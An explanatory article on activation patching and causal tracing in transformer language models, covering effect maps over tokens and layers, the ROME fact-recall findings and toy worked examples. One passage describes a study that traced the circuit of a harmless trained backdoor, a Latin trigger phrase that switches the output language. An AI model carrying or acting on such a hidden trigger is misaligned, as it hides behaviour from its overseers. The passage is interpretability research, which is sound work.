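# Causal tracing and attribution maps over tokens and layers in transformers

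## What is measured at each token and layer of a transformer?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network's computation an output depends on. A researcher runs a language model, replaces one of its internal vectors with a vector saved from another run, and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for every token of the prompt and every layer of the model gives a table of numbers called an effect map, which papers usually print as a heat map. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

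### The grid of states

A GPT-style language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most such models are decoder-only transformers, which use a single stack of layers for both the prompt and the continuation. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates that vector once per layer. The state h(i,l) is the vector at token position i after layer l. The states form a grid, with positions along one axis and layers along the other. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of the early work, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives a grid of 480 states.

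In GPT-2 the grid starts from h(i,0), the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. From there on, in the formulation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, each layer adds two vectors to the state:

h(i,l) = h(i,l−1) + a(i,l) + m(i,l)

Here a(i,l) is the output of the attention block and m(i,l) the output of the MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. The block consists of several heads working in parallel, 25 per layer in GPT-2 XL. For position i, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including i; the weights sum to one. It then multiplies the state at each of those positions by a matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Leaving out normalisation:

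head(i) = sum over j ≤ i of α(i,j) · h(j,l−1) · W

The weights α come from comparing the state at i with the state at j, so they change with the prompt, while W is fixed after training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a head as two circuits, one that determines where information comes from and one that determines what gets moved. For example, given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts the next word from the position of "in". A head that puts most of its weight on "Tower" at that position adds a transformed copy of the "Tower" state there.

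The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on one position at a time, so it moves no information between tokens. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are called neurons. In GPT-2, the MLP's input already includes what attention has just added. Some other GPT variants compute attention and the MLP in parallel, but the method is the same.

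Each layer adds to the state at a position, so that state, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs have contributed there so far. Replacing h(i,20) therefore replaces the whole sum up to layer 20, including whatever layers 1 to 19 added. Testing what layer 20 itself contributes requires replacing a(i,20) or m(i,20) and leaving the rest of the sum alone. Papers publish heat maps of both kinds, and the two can look quite different.

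After the final layer, one more matrix turns the state at the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

The sum in the attention formula stops at j = i. This restriction, called causal masking, is used because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a text at once, and a position with access to later tokens would have the answer in its input. Information therefore moves only forward through the sentence and up through the layers.

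Some entries in any effect map are fixed by the architecture and would be the same for any transformer, however it did the task. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" begin with the same token, so the states at "The" are identical in both prompts at every layer, and swapping them changes nothing. At the final layer, only the state at the last position feeds the output, so swapping that state exchanges the entire prediction and swapping any other has no effect.

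### Changing a state and reading it

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph". In statistics, a structural causal model consists of variables, functions that compute each variable from its direct causes, and outside conditions. A transformer fits this definition exactly. The prompt supplies the outside conditions, the states are the variables, and the update equation gives the direct causes of each state. For h(i,l), these are the states at positions 1 to i one layer down.

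An intervention sets one variable to a fixed value, regardless of its causes, and leaves the functions that compute the downstream variables unchanged. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes how to do this in a transformer. The model computes its states in the normal order until it reaches the chosen position and layer, where a stored vector replaces the computed state. The model then computes the remaining states as usual.

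Causal claims in medicine are hard to establish because nobody can both give and not give the same patient the same drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that language models avoid this problem, because researchers can run the same prompt under any intervention and compare the outputs. But McGrath and colleagues note that although researchers know a network's causal graph down to the last parameter, the parameters have no obvious meaning. An intervention shows exactly how a substitution changes the output, but does not by itself show what the vector represents.

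The older way of studying states was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a state, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about the property, but the model may not use that information. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that early researchers largely assumed the model did use it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can read a value from a hidden unit even though that unit doesn't affect the output. The network takes three numbers and has three hidden units, which hold the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output depends only on the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the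 first two numbers perfectly. But replacing that unit's 3 with the 9 from a run on (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6, while replacing the second unit's 6 with the 15 from that run changes the output to 15.

In controlled synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that probes could extract information from trained networks with high accuracy even when the networks' task did not require it.

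*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) ran both methods on the same vectors. The model was BERT, a transformer without causal masking, trained for the experiment to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "pugs" and "dogs", and some contained a negation. A simple algorithm can solve this task by working out how the two words are related and reversing the relation if there is a "not".

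The researchers examined 36 vectors, at three tokens and twelve layers. Probes recovered the word relation with high accuracy from 34 of them, so probing did little to narrow the search. At the most promising location, the researchers made about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples. In four subsets of the data, the largest with 98 examples, the output changed just as the algorithm predicts. Although these subsets are a small part of the data, the swaps provide evidence that BERT uses the vector at that location, which the successful probes do not.

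Probes are still a reasonable source of hypotheses about what information a model uses, but testing those hypotheses requires an intervention. Belinkov reviews studies that intervened on information that probes had found, and some of them concluded that the model did use it.

### The runs and the numbers

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with two landmark prompts. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose correct answer is "Paris". In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the one saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation matters for the answer. The replacement words must split into as many tokens as the originals so that the token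 positions in the two runs line up.

Patching can go in either direction between the clean and corrupted runs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" for patching a clean activation into the corrupted run and "noising" for patching a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising tests whether restoring a state is enough to recover the answer, while noising tests whether the model still gives the answer when that state is corrupted.

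To turn this into numbers one needs a score, Y, a single quantity computed from the output in the same way in every run. It may be the probability of "Paris". It may also be the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which is positive when the model favours Paris. The total effect is the gap that the change of prompt opens up:

total effect = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)

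For each state h(i,l) there are then two patching effects:

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with the clean h(i,l)) − Y(corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean run with the corrupted h(i,l))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Y is the logit difference and that the runs for one particular state come out as follows.

| Run | Prompt | State replaced | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The Eiffel Tower is in | none | 4 |
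| Corrupted | The Colosseum is in | none | −3 |
| Denoising | The Colosseum is in | one, with its clean value | 1 |
| Noising | The Eiffel Tower is in | one, with its corrupted value | 2 |

The total effect is 7, the denoising effect is 4 and the noising effect is 2. The definitions don't require the last two to be equal. Many papers divide both by the total effect, so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch closed the whole gap. On that scale, this state scores 0.57 by denoising and 0.29 by noising. Values can be negative if a clean state pushes the output away from the right answer.

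A full map takes one patched run for every entry, 480 for the ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, and researchers often average the maps over many pairs of prompts. (The terms are not uniform across the literature. McGrath and colleagues, for instance, use "total effect" for what happens when they replace a single component.)

All these numbers depend on the chosen pair of prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients of a patching experiment: a clean input, a corrupted input, an internal site and a score. Changing any of them changes what the map shows. Both landmark prompts are in English and call for a location. A component that handles only the language, or only the form of the question, does the same thing in both runs, so patching it will have an effect close to zero even if the model could not answer without it. To find the components that handle language, Heimersheim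 and Nanda suggest patching with activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro".

Each entry is also a single number, which gives the size of an effect but not its content. Geiger and colleagues show this with another toy network, which adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Both contribute 7 to the output, so a measure of contribution gives them the same value even though they compute different sums.

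### Where the method comes from

The underlying definitions are older than language models. Robins and Greenland analysed direct and indirect effects in epidemiology in 1992, and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) extended the analysis to causal graphs of any form, including nonlinear ones. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects recovery. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery if doctors withheld the drug but gave each patient the aspirin they would have taken under treatment. The denoising effect is the same quantity, with the corrupted prompt in place of "no drug" and a clean state in place of the aspirin. Measuring it in patients would require testing the same people both treated and untreated, which is rarely feasible, but a model needs only one more run. Vig and colleagues applied the idea to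 language models in 2020. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%. They kept "nurse" in the prompt, gave individual neurons the values they had taken with "man", ran similar tests on attention heads, and found much of the effect in relatively few components. In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced swaps they called interchange interventions, and in 2021 Geiger and colleagues turned these into a formal test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. If a network adds three numbers by first adding two, then moving the vector for that partial sum from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt with random noise and measures the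 indirect effect of every state in the grid.

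## How does causal tracing work, and what did it first find?

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where a model retrieves a fact. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the Space Needle, is in downtown, Seattle). They prompted GPT-2 XL with the subject and relation, and used the probability of the object as the score. Their method is a form of denoising, but the corrupted run has the same words as the clean run, with random noise added to the subject.

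### The procedure

Causal tracing starts with facts the model can complete. Meng and colleagues took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, a dataset they built, and had GPT-2 XL continue each text, choosing the most probable token at each step. They kept the texts in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word, cut each one off just before the object, and randomly selected 1,000.

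This selection matters because corrupting the prompt can do little to lower the performance of a model that already cannot do the task. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) ran causal tracing on statements such as "Soil absorbs oil", which the model had to label true or false. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL did poorly at this without extra training, and the causal tracing maps showed no pattern. After the researchers trained the models on the task, the maps showed clear peaks.

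The next step is to add a random vector ε to the starting vector of every token in the subject:

h*(i,0) = h(i,0) + ε

Each number in ε is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings over a sample of text. The noise vector is therefore about three times as long as the typical distance between an embedding and the average embedding. With noise, the researcher doesn't need to find a second subject that splits into the same number of tokens. Noise also doesn't favour any particular wrong answer, so the probability of the right answer is a natural score. Later researchers compared adding noise with replacing words, and the two methods can give different maps.

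Arora's *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (2023) reproduces the Space Needle example in code. GPT-2 XL splits "The Space Needle is in downtown" into seven tokens, and the first four ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") form the subject. In the clean run, the probability of "Seattle" is 97.6%. Adding noise to the four subject tokens lowers it to 2.6%, and the most probable tokens become "Los" and "San", followed closely by Toronto, Chicago and Houston. Because the model still completes "is in downtown" with a city, though the wrong one, the map that follows shows information about the subject rather than the relation.

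The researcher then restores one clean state in the noised run, keeping the noise on the subject, and records how much the probability of "Seattle" rises. This increase is the denoising effect measured in probability, which Meng and colleagues call the indirect effect.

A single draw of noise might be unrepresentative, so Meng and colleagues mapped the whole grid with ten draws and averaged the results. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this raises the number of restored runs from 480 to 4,800, plus ten corrupted runs and one clean run. A thousand prompts of that length would need 4.8 million restored runs, and adding separate maps for MLP and attention outputs would triple that number. Arora uses only one draw, so each map takes 48 × 7 = 336 restored runs, or about a minute on an ordinary graphics card.

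### Results on a thousand facts

Across the 1,000 prompts, the average probability of the correct object was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The Space Needle prompt, at nearly 98%, is far from typical of these prompts.

The averaged map has two regions of large effects. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from that position. The new discovery was an early site at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, where the effect peaks at 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring one vector at "le", several words before the answer, can close almost half of the gap (8.7 out of 18.6 points) while the rest of the subject stays noised.

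Attention may explain why the effect rises and then falls with depth. At the bottom of the network, the clean vector at "le" contains nothing about "Space", so restoring it brings back only a fragment of the name. By the middle layers of the clean run, attention has gathered information from the earlier tokens into that position. Near the top, restoring the state comes too late, because attention has already passed information from the noised version to the last token.

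This map of whole states cannot separate the contributions of the attention blocks from those of the MLPs. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the output of one MLP or one attention block at a time, but the effects were generally negligible. Each output is only one term in the sum that makes up the state, and the other terms stay corrupted. The team concluded that the decisive information builds up over many layers, so they restored the MLP or attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers together, from l−4 to l+5, and plotted the result at layer l.

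| What the researchers restored | Where | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | 8.0 |

(The last figure is a difference, calculated from a restored probability of 16.5%.) MLPs dominate at the early site, and attention is more important at the late one. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow enough to separate the peaks at both sites from their surroundings.

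The peak "at layer 17" in the MLP map comes from restoring ten layers, 13 to 22, so it does not identify a single layer that holds the fact, as *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. Implementations also differ slightly in which layer of the window they use as its label. The code in Arora restores layers l−5 to l+4 for label l, so its maps are offset by one layer from the originals. Later researchers tested whether restoring ten outputs together has the same effect as restoring them separately.

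Meng and colleagues report two different figures for the size of the early site's effect. In the main text, the effect is 8.7 points. In the appendix, they write that restoring the state around layer 15 raises the probability from 8.47% to 15.0% on average, which is only about 6.5 points. An effect of 8.7 points would require a restored probability of about 17.2%. They also give 15.0% for restoring the ten MLP outputs, which fits the 6.6 points reported for those outputs in the main text. The appendix figure for the single state may therefore be a slip.

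These averages also understate the effects in individual prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each prompt, restoring one state at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5% on average. Restoring the best set of ten consecutive MLP outputs raised it to 23.6%, close to the 27.0% of the clean run. Part of the difference comes from choosing the largest of many noisy numbers, but it also suggests that the effect peaks at different layers for different facts, which lowers the average at any fixed layer.

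### Severing the MLPs

The maps so far don't show how a restored state has its effect. A clean state at layer 5 might help because MLPs in later layers use it to add something useful, or because attention at the last token uses it directly. In the second case, the MLPs at the subject would not be needed.

To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the chosen token in the corrupted run. They then restored single states as before, but held those MLP outputs at their recorded values, so the restored state could affect the prediction only through paths that bypass the MLPs at that token.

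With the MLPs severed in this way, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in the higher layers kept most of theirs. The researchers saw no such difference between layers when they severed the attention blocks instead. They interpreted this to mean that a low-layer state identifies the subject but does not yet contain the fact, and that the MLPs in the middle layers have to process it first. A state from above those layers already includes what the MLPs added.

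This experiment restores one state at a time, so it supports the role of the MLPs without relying on the ten-layer runs. One weakness is that a severed MLP still adds to the sum a vector computed from the noised subject. A state restored at layer 5 has more than forty such vectors added to it, compared with only a few for a state restored at layer 40, so this interference alone would likely weaken the effect of restoration more at low layers. The attention test partly addresses this concern, because severed attention blocks also keep adding vectors from the corrupted run, and they did not produce the same gap.

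### Exceptions

Meng and colleagues show several prompts in which the last subject token is not the decisive one. For "NTFS", a file system made by Microsoft, the usual pattern holds, and the MLP effects are strongest at the last letter. For "Windows Media Player", also made by Microsoft, the decisive token is "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media". For the Tokyo headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the prediction depends on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". In both exceptions, an early word is enough to determine the answer without the rest of the name.

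Other exceptions look more like guessing than recall. In a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the answer seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame", which suggests France whoever the person is. In a prompt about a musician's instrument, no run of MLP outputs within the name was decisive, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" to guess the piano. A prompt can therefore pass the test for a known fact even when the model has little information about the subject.

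The length of the subject also matters. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated causal tracing on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. In all the models it covered, the effect increased at the token right after the subject. Its explanation is that the model can collect information across the tokens of a longer name and combine it at the last one, but with a one-token name it does some of this work at the next token. If so, the location of the early site depends less on where the subject ends than on where the model has first had enough tokens to combine the information about it.

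### Other kinds of noise and other models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the early site appears only because the noise ends there. In the main experiment, the last subject token is always the last corrupted token, so the set-up itself could produce a peak at that position. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller, since this made the relation harder for the model to process. But the peak stayed at the last subject token, and the MLPs still had a pronounced effect there.

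They also changed the kind of noise. In one test they drew it from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, and in another from a uniform distribution between −3σ and 3σ. Both gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. Smaller effects are expected because both kinds of noise are weaker than the original. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7σ instead of 3σ. Because these tests change the shape and strength of the noise together, they cannot separate the effect of one from the other.

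The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues traced smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). GPT-J has 28 layers, compared with 48 in GPT-2 XL, but it also has an early site at the last subject token where MLPs dominate and a late site where attention dominates. Attention in the first few layers at the last subject token is more visible in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggest that a shallower model has to gather the subject's name within a layer or two, while a deeper one can do this over more layers.

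*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in four newer models. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, are masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and so can use words on both sides of a position. In a GPT-style model, the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name, which by itself could explain the early site. In LLaDA and Dream, every position has access to the whole name, yet the early MLP site is still at the last subject token. Dream may have inherited it, since its training started from the weights of Qwen, an ordinary left-to-right model. Single layers again contributed little, and the researchers again restored several together.

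### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used these traces to form a hypothesis about how GPT models recall facts. The state at the last token of "The Space Needle" identifies the subject. Each MLP in the middle layers takes that state as input and adds information it stores about the subject, perhaps including that it is in Seattle. These additions accumulate in the state, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces "Seattle".

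Under this hypothesis, factual recall happens in the MLPs of a range of middle layers, at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues also proposed that the order of the layers within this range has no special importance, so any of these MLPs could store any fact equally well. They based this on earlier work in which swapping a transformer's layers changed its behaviour very little. They did not extend the hypothesis to logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which they had not studied.

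Causal tracing does not test this hypothesis directly, because it changes activations during a run, while the hypothesis is about what is stored in the weights, which stay fixed. Meng and colleagues therefore tested it separately by editing the weights of a single MLP to replace one fact with another, and they took the success of these edits as confirmation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later contested this conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that a layer's tracing effect was almost unrelated to how well an edit at that layer worked.

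## What kind of vector or matrix is the result?

Tracing one prompt produces a matrix of real numbers, with one row per layer and one column per token position. The entry at layer l and position i is the denoising effect of the state h(i,l) in a denoising map, or its noising effect in a noising map. Meng and colleagues plot the transpose, with tokens from top to bottom and layers from left to right. They also number layers from 0, so their peak at "layer 15" is at the sixteenth layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* uses two symbols for every vector between layers, because the output of one layer is the input of the next. The same result can therefore appear one row apart in two maps of the same model.

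The matrix is far smaller than the states it describes. A state in GPT-2 XL is a vector of 1,600 numbers, so the 480 states of a ten-token prompt contain 768,000 numbers, while the map contains 480. Restoring a state replaces all 1,600 numbers together, and the entry records how much this changes one score. It doesn't show which of the 1,600 mattered or how the rest of the output changed. Patching only part of a vector can help narrow down what mattered. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, compares the effect of a whole state with the effect of its top two principal components, the two directions in which the states vary most. To capture the rest of the output, a researcher could record the change in every logit, but each entry would then be a vector of about 50,000 numbers, which no heat map can display.

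### A network small enough to trace by hand

Suppose a network has three tokens and two layers, and each state is a single number. Token 1 starts at 1 in the clean run and at 0 in the corrupted run. Tokens 2 and 3 start at 0 in both. Each layer adds token 1's value to token 3, and the score Y is token 3's final value. In the clean run, token 3 goes from 0 to 1 to 2, so Y is 2. In the corrupted run, every value stays at 0, so Y is 0 and the total effect is 2.

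We then restore one clean state at a time in the corrupted run. Restoring token 1 at layer 0 repairs the input, so both layers add 1 and Y rises to 2. Tokens 2 and 3 start at 0 in both runs, so restoring them there does not change Y.

Restoring token 1 after layer 1 doesn't change the first addition but corrects the second, so Y is 1. Restoring token 3 instead gives it the 1 that layer 1 would have added without the corruption. Layer 2 then adds token 1's corrupted value, 0, so Y is again 1.

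After layer 2, no later layer uses token 1, so restoring it has no effect. Restoring token 3 sets Y to 2 directly.

| After layer | Clean states (tokens 1, 2, 3) | Denoising effects (tokens 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

Token 1 holds the same number at every layer of the clean run, but its effects fall from 2 to 1 to 0 because each entry depends on both what the state contains and what the remaining layers do with it. A falling column therefore doesn't show that information has left the token.

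Researchers often publish only one row or column of the matrix. A row, such as (1, 0, 1), is a vector over positions at one layer, and a column, such as (2, 1, 0), is a vector over layers at one position.

### Entries that the architecture fixes

The architecture fixes some entries in advance. Every column to the left of the first corrupted token contains only zeros, because causal masking makes the states there identical in both runs. (Token 2's zeros in the toy network have a different cause: it comes after the corrupted token, but no information passes through it.)

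The entry for the last token at the last layer equals the total effect, because the model computes its logits from that state alone. In the 2022 trace, this corner entry must therefore be 18.6 points, more than twice the 8.7 points of the early site. A bright corner is expected and is not a finding about the model. The useful information in the last column is how many layers below the corner the effect begins to rise.

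Restoring all positions of any one layer together also gives the total effect, because every state at layer l+1 is a function of the states at layer l. If h(1,l) to h(T,l) all have their clean values, then so do all the states above them, and the run ends with the clean output. In the toy network, restoring the whole middle row sets the states of tokens 1 and 3 to 1, and layer 2 then brings token 3's state to 2.

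*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines how a model chooses between rewards at different times. It patches only the last token before the model's choice, because patching all positions of the residual stream would give every layer the same score. The result is a vector over layers for each of five quantities: the state before a layer, the attention output, the state between attention and MLP, the MLP output, and the state after the layer. Since the state after one layer is the state before the next, the first and last of these vectors hold the same numbers, shifted by one place.

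These identities are useful for checking code. If the corner entry differs from the total effect, something is wrong with the patching. The zero columns appear only with causal masking, so they are absent from BERT and masked diffusion models. The corner and whole-layer results hold for states but not for attention or MLP outputs, because restoring one term of the sum leaves the others corrupted.

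### Why the entries need not add up

Each row of the toy map sums to 2, the total effect, only because every step in that network is an addition. Rows in real maps need not sum to the total effect, so their entries can't generally be read as each state's share of the answer.

If the same network is scored by the square of token 3's final value, the clean score and the total effect are both 4. Restoring token 1's state after layer 1 brings token 3's final value to 1, which gives a score of 1, and restoring token 3's state there also gives a score of 1. The row is still (1, 0, 1) and sums to 2, half the total effect. Restoring both states together brings token 3's final value to 2 and the score to 4, as the whole-layer identity requires. The remaining 2 appears only when both states are restored, so the row omits it. Transformers contain many such nonlinear steps, in the MLPs, the attention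 weights and the softmax.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for noising. The effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus one extra term, positive or negative, for every subset of two or more components. Ten positions in one row have 1,013 such subsets.

The extra terms can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on a task called indirect object identification. Given a text like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads that does most of this work. Replacing the outputs of those 26 heads with values from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. The two figures sum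 to 6.19, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Damaging the whole set did less harm than damaging the circuit alone, and this held in 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. (Some gradient methods produce entries that sum to the total effect by design, but patching does not.)

Adding entries down a column is a mistake even in a purely additive network. Token 1's column in the original toy sums to 3, which is more than the total effect, and all nine entries sum to 6. Restoring token 1 at layer 0 also makes its state clean at layer 1, so the 2 in the first row already includes the 1 below it. Token 3's column overlaps in the other direction, since its final value of 2 includes the 1 it had after layer 1. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general case, in which a component restored in a late layer was computed from clean versions of everything below it, so it can repair the output even though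 the earlier components stay corrupted. If a piece of information stays at one token through ten layers, a column sum may count it ten times.

A map of what each layer adds avoids this overlap. In the toy network, both additions are at token 3, so both rows of the map of layer outputs are (0, 0, 1) and its entries sum to 2. But token 1 scores zero in both rows, although all the information comes from it, because a map of attention outputs credits the position that receives information. A map of states credits any position that holds information still in use.

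### Heads, positions and streams

Patching attention heads one by one adds another axis. Heimersheim and Nanda index such a patch by layer, head and position, so the full result is a three-way array. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the array has 48 × 25 × 10 = 12,000 entries, each needing its own run. The basic patch in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces one head's output at one position and lets every other component run as usual.

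The length of the head axis can depend on where in the head the researcher patches. In many recent models, several heads share the matrices that produce their keys and values, the vectors that attention compares and copies. A layer may therefore have 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values to patch. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* patches after each head has computed its own weighted sum of values, so that it can change each head separately.

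Most papers print a layer-by-head matrix instead, and they remove the position axis in different ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch a head at all positions simultaneously, while others patch it only at the last token. Neither is the same as summing the three-way array over positions, for the reasons just given. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also changes the patch itself by inserting each head's average output over many clean runs, a vector that may not occur in any single run. It then measures the rise in the probability of the right answer. A layer-by-head map doesn't show these choices, so two maps with the same axes can measure different things.

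Entries for single heads also tend to be small. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* reports that restoring one head's clean output has almost no effect when the rest of the state stays corrupted. It therefore restores the state from the layer below together with the head, and shows the effect of restoring that state alone as a baseline.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) presents maps of two shapes for the same models. The models were trained to have a harmless backdoor, so that a three-word Latin phrase makes them switch from English to French or German. The clean prompt ends with the real phrase, and the corrupted prompt ends with a fake phrase that has the same number of tokens. The score is the log-probability of the first token of the continuation.

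Their layer-by-head matrix for the 8-billion-parameter model has its largest values in the upper third of the network, including one head in layer 27 and two in layer 30 for French. In their layer-by-position matrix, which covers the tokens of the phrase, the effect instead becomes concentrated on the final token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers. These results are compatible because the position map shows where the final token's state is enough to change the answer, while the head map shows which heads' outputs change it.

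Knowing which entries are fixed helps in reading the position map. Everything before the phrase is the same in both runs, so those columns can be left out without losing information. The phrase ends the prompt, so its final token must score the total effect at the top layer in any model that responds to the backdoor. The finding is the layer at which the final token first reaches that score. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the German phrase produced a different path, with the effect first appearing at an earlier token and moving to the final one around layer 12. A vector over layers at the final token would not have included the effect at the earlier token.

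In some newer designs, the state at each token is a matrix instead of a vector. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams, so each token's state consists of four vectors. They patched one stream at one layer at a time to get a layer-by-stream map. Streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 kept a strong effect into the middle layers. Because one stream is only part of the state, restoring it at the top layer does not necessarily restore the output.

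### Negative entries and normalisation

For "Mitsubishi Electric", Meng and colleagues found that restoring the clean state at "Electric" had a negative effect, making the right answer less likely. In their largest model, GPT-NeoX, states before the last subject token had negative effects even on average, possibly because a half-restored name resembles the name of something else.

Some components work against the right answer in ordinary runs too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting either of two heads in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference, by 1.25 for one and 0.83 for the other, so their noising effects are −1.25 and −0.83. A heat map whose colour scale starts at zero would show both heads as having no effect.

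The map has no negative values if the score is never negative. Peng and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the patch, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They chose it because their model knew few facts; only 65 of 21,919 CounterFact prompts passed their check. Their map shows how much each stream changes the output, but not whether the change is helpful or harmful.

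Dividing each entry by the total effect puts prompts on a common scale, where the corner entry is always 1. This only changes the units for a single prompt, but the average over many prompts depends on whether the division comes before or after the averaging. Suppose one prompt has a total effect of 50 points and a certain state restores 25 of them, while another has a total effect of 2 points and the same state restores none. Averaging first gives 12.5/26, or 48%. Dividing first gives 50% and 0%, which average to 25%. Averaging first gives more weight to prompts with large total effects, while dividing first weights all prompts equally.

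Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) divide first in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, so they have to handle very small denominators. If the total effect is half a point and a restored state happens to lower the probability by one point, the normalised effect is −2. They limit all values to between −1 and 1, reasoning that a patch should not restore more than the clean probability. This is a reasonable guard against noise, but it can also remove real effects because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, restoring helpful components while leaving out harmful ones can recover more than the full performance.

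The total effect can also be negative. Among 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 22 for which noise on the subject raised the probability of the answer. For some of these, the answer can be inferred without the subject. Saynova and colleagues divide by the absolute value of the total effect, so a state that raises the probability keeps a positive sign. The corner entry for a prompt with a negative total effect is −1.

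### Averaging over prompts

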